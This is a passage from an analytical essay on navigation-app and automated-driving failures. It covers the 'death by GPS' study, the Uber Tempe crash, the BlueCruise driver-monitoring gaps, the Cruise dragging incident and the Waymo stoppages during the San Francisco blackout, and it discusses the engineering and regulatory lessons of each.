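No official body keeps a count of accidents like these. For *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) contacted police departments and American safety agencies, found no such dataset, and built one from newspapers. They searched a news database for English-language articles from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant ones. Removing opinion columns and duplicates left 158 separate incidents. Two researchers with training in geography and computer science classified each one, after first comparing their judgements on 40 shared articles and agreeing well.

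Fifty-two people died in these incidents, and another 23 incidents caused serious injury. There were 90 crashes, 51 of which were single-vehicle crashes. In 31 cases the vehicle became stranded or stuck, and 25 cases were long detours. In one of these, a group of skiers heading for the Alpine resort of La Plagne arrived at Plagne, 715 km away. The rest involved driving on the wrong side of the road or trespassing.

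The researchers could identify a technological cause in about 120 incidents:

| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong information about a road | 64 |
| – its surface, width or other physical features | 30 |
| – clearance height | 17 |
| – a temporary blockage | 3 |
| – other information, such as traffic rules | 14 |
| Unclear instructions or display | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unexplained choice of route | 18 |
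| Confusion between similar place names | 8 |
| Address placed at the wrong point | 7 |
| Missing or wrong roads and other map objects | 5 |

Missing closures account for only a small share of these incidents. Far more often, the road was open but unsuitable for the vehicle, like a dirt track for a family car or a low bridge for a lorry. This still happens. In November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut along a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff warned about the app again in the summer of 2026, according to *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026). Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies should not add a road until they know at least its surface and clearance height.

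The counts are weak evidence of how common these incidents are. Newspapers are more likely to report deaths than inconveniences, so the share of incidents that were fatal, 28 per cent, is probably too high. But when a driver dies alone, there may be nobody to report that an app was involved. Nearly all the articles came from five English-speaking countries. The study also has no figure for the journeys that ended safely, and Lin and colleagues accept that navigation apps have probably saved many lives.

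Of the incidents they were able to classify, 78 per cent involved people from outside the area, but more than a third of all cases remained unclassified. They propose a separate mode for visitors, with simpler routes. Paxson's case shows a weakness in that idea. He lived in Hickory, so software that went by his home address would have treated him as a local, though his family said he hardly knew the road.

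### Feeds, reports and expiry dates

To keep drivers off closed roads, road authorities can publish each closure, with its location and its start and end times, in an official feed that map companies can load automatically. This works for roads that have an authority, but no public body maintained the bridge in Hickory, so an official feed may well have left it out.

User reports can fill such gaps if somebody acts on them, but some will be wrong, and a false closure also does harm. In September 2026, Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent its traffic down a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three villages in Perthshire could not get out of their homes. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of traffic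 problems. A provider therefore has good reason to want more evidence before marking a trunk road as closed than before marking a little-used bridge as closed, where a mistake delays a few drivers by four minutes each.

When a driver reports a crash or an object on the road, Google Maps asks others to confirm it, and the report normally expires if nobody does. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault that kept old reports on the map for hours or days in October 2026. That fault was mostly a nuisance, but the normal rule would be more dangerous if a provider applied it to a missing bridge. Few drivers would be on the unusable road to confirm the report, so the warning could expire while the bridge was still missing.

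It would be safer for navigation apps to assume a road is open only for a limited time unless new evidence confirms it. Phones running the app show which roads people drive on, and the Paxson family's lawyers argue that Google should have noticed that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. A simple calculation supports their argument. If phones cross a quiet road once a week on average, and the crossings are independent, the chance of recording none in 13 weeks while the road remains open is e⁻¹³, or about two in a million. A road can lose its traffic for harmless reasons, so a lack of crossings doesn't prove that it is closed, but it is a good reason to check the road, warn the driver that the data is old, or prefer the detour in the meantime. The same check could have helped in Scotland, where any car moving normally along the A9 was evidence that the road was open. In Los Angeles, the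 sudden absence of cars from some roads during an evacuation was a warning sign, but the apps apparently favored those roads because they were empty.

Unlike these measures, a barrier needs no data, so it protects even drivers with an old map, a different app or no phone signal.

### Whether the driver remains responsible

Navigation devices commonly warn users to pay attention to their surroundings, and many people conclude that a driver who follows bad directions is at fault. That conclusion is tempting for some of the incidents in Lin and colleagues' study. One driver continued for 48 km on the wrong side of a highway, and the drivers in Los Angeles could presumably see smoke.

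That reply is much weaker in the Hickory case. At 35 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs about 70 m to stop, even with firm braking. Paxson would have had to see from that distance that the road ahead was missing, at night and in the rain, with no sign or barrier to warn him. The app did not help him judge how far to trust it, because it drew the bridge like any other passable road.

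Lin and colleagues argue that designers have a duty to help people avoid such errors, and that blanket warnings are known to be ineffective. I think they are right about the engineering, whatever a court decides about liability. The driver, the bridge's owners and the map company could each have prevented the accident, but only the owners and the company had years to do so. A driverless car has no driver to share the blame. Waymo changed its maps after one of its cars entered floodwater.

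## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018, and the limits of a supervising driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch it and take over if it made a mistake. The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 m away. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's data.

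### From first detection to impact

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a roof-mounted lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. The car was on its second lap of an 11-mile test route, driving in the right-hand lane at the speed limit of 45 mph. The road was dry and the street lights were working. The woman was crossing from the left, outside a crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an annex to the main investigation.

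| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
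| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; suppression ends, alarm sounds, gentle slowing planned |
| 0.02 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

The car hit her at about 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed slightly before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

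The Uber car had enough room to stop. At 45 mph, with a half-second delay and firm braking of 4 m/s², a car needs about 61 m to stop. The Uber car was that far from the woman roughly three seconds before impact, while its software was switching her label between "vehicle" and "other".

### Why the car did not predict that she would cross

Self-driving software usually learns to recognise objects from examples. Uber's software then applied rules to predict what each kind of object would do next. If it labelled an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it generally assigned that object the goal of travelling along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and predicted that the object would stay where it was. It counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if the object was already directly in the car's path.

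The software also used an object's past positions, which should have shown that the woman was moving steadily sideways. But each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions. Without that history, it usually predicted that she would stand still. When the label stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane to the car's left. Neither prediction put her in the car's path.

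The correct label would not have completely solved the problem, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for people who cross outside crosswalks. The software could still predict pedestrians' paths from their measured speed, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

Uber could have foreseen that pedestrians would cross this road away from the crosswalk. The central reservation had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians there in 24 hours, though a musical event nearby probably raised the number. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

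The sensors had detected the woman, so better ones would probably have made little difference. The software misinterpreted the data and failed to predict her path. Judging from the lane widths, she covered about 9 m of road in the 5.6 seconds, a brisk walking pace. A simpler program that projected any object's motion forward, whatever its label, would probably have predicted the collision much sooner.

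### One second without braking

The system first detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed its planned braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

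After that second, the system braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even if hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

When suppression began, the car was about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Even with instant braking at 7 m/s², it would have needed 26 m to stop, and under Uber's limit braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to that level. But if hard braking had begun immediately and built up at 20 m/s³, the faster rate Uber allowed after the crash, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph instead of 39. This is a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, but it supports the finding in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that ruling out braking when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous.

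The delay was also supposed to give the operator time to act, but the alarm sounded only when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. After a disengagement warning 19 minutes earlier, she had taken three seconds to assume control.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequency, so each could misread the other's signals, and because the brake module could not choose between commands from the two systems.

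Both problems were real, but Uber solved them after the crash by changing its radar frequency and agreeing on priorities with Volvo. Switching off Volvo's functions had removed a check that did not depend on Uber's labels or predictions. The NTSB concluded that doing this without fully replacing them increased the risk.

Uber made other changes before returning to public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it no longer suppressed braking. Uber replayed the Tempe sensor data through a newer version, which recognised a pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash it had already studied. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but that finding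 covers only driving at up to 25 mph.

### The operator and her employer

The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console and was streaming a television show. She looked away from the road for long periods throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow the car.

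Uber originally put two people in each test car. It removed the second after installing a tablet that simplified the work, but this left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching the road. A camera recorded the operator, but Uber rarely reviewed such recordings. After the crash, it restored the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time.

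The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The board does not assign legal blame, so its wording should not be read as ranking guilt. Still, putting the operator first is slightly misleading about the engineering, because Uber knew its system was unfinished, left emergencies to one person, and had little way of knowing whether she was watching.

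Among its recommendations, the NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require every company testing such systems on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to evaluate how each company monitors its operators. The NTSB also asked Arizona to have experts review applications before granting test permits.

### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency of people who supervise an automated system to stop checking it properly, usually because it has worked well so far. Each time the system handles an ordinary situation, the next check seems less necessary. A safer system can therefore be harder to supervise, because it fails less often and the supervisor gets less practice at catching its failures.

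People are poor at watching for rare hazards, even when they try. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites an experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which participants briefly viewed road scenes. When only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials.

Telling drivers to pay attention has limited effect. In the 2016 Florida crash, the driver had Autopilot engaged for 37 minutes, during which the system detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. This was far less than the instructions required, though it does not prove he was looking elsewhere. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed owners about partial automation. Between 12 and 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable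 treating it as fully self-driving.

The same institute compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance functions, such as emergency braking. The partially automated cars did not crash less often. This is evidence against the idea that adding automated steering with a supervising driver makes a car safer than crash-avoidance functions alone, though the cars were from model years 2013 to 2019.

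### San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

Two fatal crashes within nine days show that little had changed for drivers of ordinary cars. Each time, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at night while using BlueCruise, a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. The NTSB found no record of braking or evasive steering by the driver or the system in either crash.

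In San Antonio on 24 February, the Ford was travelling at about 75 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda at least five seconds earlier. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 m. An attentive driver who took 2.5 seconds to react and then braked firmly would have needed about 225 m to stop. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

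On 3 March, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia with a 45 mph limit. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota, and both the Hyundai and Toyota drivers died. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08. She was probably also using her phone.

Speed mattered more here because the bend and the crest of the road limited the view to about 160 m. On the same assumptions, a driver needs about 210 m to stop from 72 mph but only about 100 m from 45 mph. A car swerving out of the way also reduced how long the Ford's driver could see the Hyundai.

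The Philadelphia car's recorded camera and radar data, combined, showed a moving vehicle two seconds before impact, probably the one that swerved. For more than a second after that, the data showed nothing ahead. The stationary Hyundai appeared only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of 0, and automatic braking required a score of 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it sounded.

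Ford's design made a late response more likely. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges can resemble stopped cars on radar. Emergency braking could in principle respond at any speed, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach a high enough confidence level in such conditions. As in Tempe, engineers had limited automatic braking because of false alarms and relied on a human to respond to the remaining hazards. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph restriction.

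### What the driver monitoring missed

BlueCruise used a camera on the steering column to track the driver's gaze. It alerted the driver after five seconds of looking away from the road. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the timer.

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between and after these glances he looked ahead for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. These looks ahead were too brief for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard but long enough to keep restarting the timer, and the system classified him as attentive. It had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, so he had evidently looked up and then down again. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

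The Philadelphia driver appeared to be watching the road throughout the last five seconds, according to the monitoring data. A photograph from the same camera showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone. The system classified him as looking through the windscreen every time, because the camera's view didn't include anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

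Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, already has stricter criteria. It expects an alert when the driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The driver must look ahead for two seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded the ten-second limit, by the NTSB's estimate. Euro NCAP also tests whether a system can detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

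Better monitoring would help, but it has limits. At 75 mph, a car travels 100 m in the three seconds before even the stricter alert. A camera can measure where drivers are looking, but they can watch the road while thinking about something else. The NTSB therefore also favours keeping drivers involved, for example by letting them share the steering with the system. This approach works only in systems that require hands on the wheel.

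The board's probable causes again began with the drivers, who failed to respond because of distraction and, in Philadelphia, alcohol. It made six new recommendations:

- NHTSA should require driver monitoring that counts repeated short glances, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and gives alerts promptly.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record how their automation and driver alerts were working before a crash.
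- NHTSA should require them to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes automatically.
- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can handle.
- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles.
- Ford should prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, and should limit speeding while it is active.

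The two recommendations on recording and notification address large gaps in the evidence. The main BlueCruise recorder in the San Antonio car saved no data about the crash. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the other crash a month after it happened, when investigators called. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA and Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, so the difference is weak evidence of which system is safer.

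### An experiment on silent failures

Better displays might also help a supervising driver. Wang and colleagues used a driving simulator to test windscreen displays that showed detected objects and the planned path. The participants were experienced drivers aged 23 to 42, half of them women. Each drove with one version of the display, either by day or at night, and faced six silent failures, three with the hazard in plain view and three with it hidden at first.

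The researchers recorded whether each driver took over before the collision and how early. The drivers also answered questionnaires on their awareness, trust and sense of safety, and wore sensors that measured brain and muscle activity.

Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events with reported results, or about 85 per cent. They took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about a second later when the hazard was hidden. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over. But the displays raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often. The paper's interpretation, that the displays helped indirectly, is plausible. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so a successful takeover may itself have raised the rating.

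Each display had only 12 drivers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The paper is also inconsistent about night driving. Its results show lower awareness at night, but its discussion describes higher awareness and bases a theory of night-time vigilance on it.

The definition of success was also generous. A driver succeeded by turning the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way, and the simulator then paused. On average, drivers did this 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. At the Tempe car's speed of 43 mph, that would leave about 21 m, less than the car needed to stop even at its hardest permitted braking.

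Simulators are good for comparing displays because researchers can safely repeat the same dangerous failure and change one thing at a time. They are much less suited to measuring complacency. These participants had practised a silent failure beforehand and then met six more in one session, so they had good reason to keep watching. The San Antonio driver had much longer to get used to his Ford, which he had bought new and which had covered nearly 12,000 miles.

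## When stopping or pulling over adds danger: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco blackout of 2025

When a driverless taxi's software cannot cope, its usual fallback is to slow down, pull over if it can, and stop with its hazard lights flashing. According to *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026), the reasoning is that a vehicle that moves less is less likely to hit anything. This assumes that other traffic can get round a stationary car, and that the system's picture of its surroundings, although too poor for normal driving, is still good enough to choose when and where to stop.

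In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it. In December 2025, a power cut left Waymo robotaxis in the same city standing at dark traffic lights, waiting for a human to confirm that they could go.

### The collision at 5th and Market

General Motors owned most of Cruise. After the crash, the engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of the engineering analysis blacked out.

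At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, where the Cruise car was travelling at about 18 mph with no passengers. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It began braking only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph.

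The recorded speeds suggest that the Cruise car could have avoided the woman if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the second impact, though Exponent doubted this. At 18 mph, a car with a half-second delay and firm braking stops in about 12 m, and the Cruise car covered about 23 m in those 2.9 seconds. Its software used deep learning to predict how people and vehicles would move. The paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the car's own way.

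Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, also argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the car could still have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. That is correct, but it allows no time for recognising her. If the car had braked hard, at 7 m/s², after a half-second delay, it would have hit her at about 13 mph.

### Why the car moved again

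The car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after the impact. One twentieth of a second later, it started moving again.

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car took the impact, and how severe the collision seemed. In this case, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, while a side impact led to the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

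The software inferred where the impact had occurred from the positions of the objects it had been tracking just before contact. At that moment the woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

Even then, the car could have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map misplaced the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car drove on for about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the woman.

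Cruise's software was wrong about where the pedestrian was. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. In Tempe, Uber's software had kept changing a pedestrian's label, but labeling was not the problem here because Cruise's software treated anything it hit as a possible person unless it was a vehicle or other large object.

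A fault check on the wheels ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, so the left front wheel spun and the left rear wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software detected the mismatch 5.8 seconds after the impact and brought the car to a stop three seconds later. Without the check, Koopman notes, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The check worked because it used different evidence than the tracking software did, and it didn't need to identify the cause.

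Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them reported seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Koopman argues that the car should have needed the staff's approval before it moved again. He suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly. Two months before the collision, about ten of its cars had stopped in the North Beach district and blocked the narrow streets.

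This motive seems plausible, though neither investigation examined Cruise's safety engineering practices. In any case, waiting a few seconds would have delayed very little traffic. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

### The recall

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023. It said the car would have remained stationary with the updated version. Cruise estimated that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one about every three and a half months at the higher rate, or about every three years at the lower.

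The update corrected the car's response to collisions in which a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of it. Cruise installed it in the test cars that still had human supervisors. NHTSA, the federal regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, noting in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had ceased operations and that none of its systems remained on public roads. The evidence that the update worked is therefore mostly Cruise's own statement.

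### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff met several public bodies that day, planning to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody in those meetings described the dragging aloud. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the full video within hours, but its written report that day left out the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash.

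The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives a different account of its own meeting. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video or tried to, but could not establish which version the DMV saw. The firm did not interview anyone from the regulators.

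Cruise's driverless cars meanwhile stayed on the road with the same software for about three weeks. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24 per cent of its workforce.

The financial penalties were small by comparison. Under a consent order with NHTSA, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and report regularly on its operations. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi rides, settled with Cruise for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted a three-year agreement under which prosecutors could revive the charge if the company broke the terms.

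Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. But in November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Companies sometimes settle to avoid a trial, but this admission carries more weight than a finding by the company's own lawyers.

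### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco at the height of the outage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Nearly a third of the city lost power, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes the software first asks a remote human for confirmation, and the car waits for the reply. Waymo had adopted this step as a precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed some replies.

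Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the CPUC that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area for at least part of the time between noon and 11 p.m. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 per cent of these ended when the car drove on by itself, while up to 64 required somebody to retrieve the car. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total doesn't show how many resulted from slow replies.

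The city's evidence is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the fire, police and emergency management departments. It describes three cases in which Waymo cars hindered the fire department:

- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it so that more crews could get through.
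- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a stationary Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
- At about 5:43 p.m., a Waymo car was blocking a street that a fire crew needed to use. Ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.

Waymo told the CPUC that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. That may be true of the signals, but the car at the substation was an early warning. Dispatchers also began calling Waymo's hotline for emergency services at about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge Waymo describes. By 8 p.m. they had made 31 calls, averaging five minutes each, including one that lasted 53 minutes, and had spent most of that time on hold.

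Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The fault that stranded the cars therefore also delayed Waymo's answers to emergency crews calling to have them moved. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the road.

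SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records can't reliably separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. It also thinks many incidents went unreported because staff were busy with the emergency.

### How one cause overloads a help desk

A company can employ far fewer remote staff than it has cars because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose 100 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can clear 200 requests a minute. If cars independently send an average of 150 a minute, the number in any given minute typically differs from that average by about 12, the square root of 150. More than 200 requests would arrive in fewer than one minute in 10,000, and the agents would soon catch up.

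In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because the same dark signals prompt the same question from many cars at once. If requests arrive at a rate λ, agents can clear them at a lower rate μ, and the surge lasts for time t, then

requests waiting = (λ − μ)t

wait for a new request = (λ − μ)t/μ

At 300 arrivals a minute, the queue grows by 100 a minute. After ten minutes, 1,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait five minutes. If arrivals then fall back to 150 a minute, the agents can reduce the backlog by only 50 a minute, so clearing it takes another 20 minutes. This may help explain why the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, although the cars also needed time to park or return to their depots.

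A fleet of 829 cars could not have 1,000 cars waiting. In a smaller fleet, the queue levels off because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then a large share of the fleet is stopped.

Stationary cars can also cause more requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free a particular car before the rest can move. If they answer requests in the wrong order, delays can be much longer than a staff shortage alone would cause. Writing before Waymo published its explanation, Smith also considered whether the cars had lost their wireless connection. Waymo attributed the problem to the backlog of requests instead, but in an earthquake the connection could fail too, and then extra staff would not help.

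Answering 300 requests a minute would take 150 agents, 50 of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is more practical. Once staff have confirmed that several neighbouring signals are dark, they should rarely need to answer the same question about the next one.

### Waymo's changes and the regulators' response

By the end of January 2026, Waymo could mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It had also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Both changes address the cause well, but the first also lets cars cross more junctions without a human check, which is safe only if they handle dark signals as reliably as Waymo believes.

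The alert addresses a criticism Koopman made in Fortune (2025). He called the episode an "operational management failure" and argued that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having problems. Waymo suspended it almost an hour after the surge began. An alert can shorten that delay if managers are prepared to stop the service when it sounds.

The blackout renewed calls for stricter regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In January 2026, the CPUC asked companies about the stoppages as part of its work on new rules for driverless taxis. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that those rules needed to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, and for joint exercises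 with city agencies. It also wanted data on where cars had stopped and for how long, which Waymo treats as confidential.

The city has the better argument on data, since it cannot plan ambulance routes around blockages without knowing where they occurred. Waymo apologised at the city's hearing, and both sides agreed that companies rely too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars.

Two later disruptions had other causes, so they did not test the changes for dark signals. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, Waymo paused its service there after several cars got stuck at flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Both disruptions suggest that a single event can still immobilise several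 cars at once.

### A blocked ambulance in Austin

A single car can obstruct an emergency crew. After a shooting in Austin, Texas, in 2026 that killed three people and put 14 in hospital, a robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved the robotaxi. Tandon and colleagues use the case to argue that collision avoidance is too narrow a test of safety. They collected similar incidents from news reports, public hearings and city documents, but acknowledge that the sample is small and that nobody keeps a complete record.

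The paper's main proposal is that a police officer or paramedic controlling a scene should be able to direct a driverless car with a gesture or spoken instruction, without first calling the company. It cites one experimental system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. Those tests used a limited set of gestures in controlled conditions, whereas a real emergency may involve smoke, darkness or people standing in the way. The paper therefore recommends that, before acting, the software estimate how likely it is that it has read the gesture correctly and that the person has authority to direct the car.

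They also propose that cars use official data on roadworks and closures, and that companies develop better remote assistance and remote driving. Gesture recognition might well have helped in Austin, where people on the scene could direct the car, but it would have helped much less at a dark junction with no police officer. Remote driving would probably have made the blackout queue longer, because steering a car takes more of an agent's time than answering a question.

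The paper's summary of the Cruise crash is misleading because it attributes the added harm to the car's sudden stop. Exponent's timeline shows that the car dragged the woman when it moved again after that stop.

### What a fallback needs to establish first

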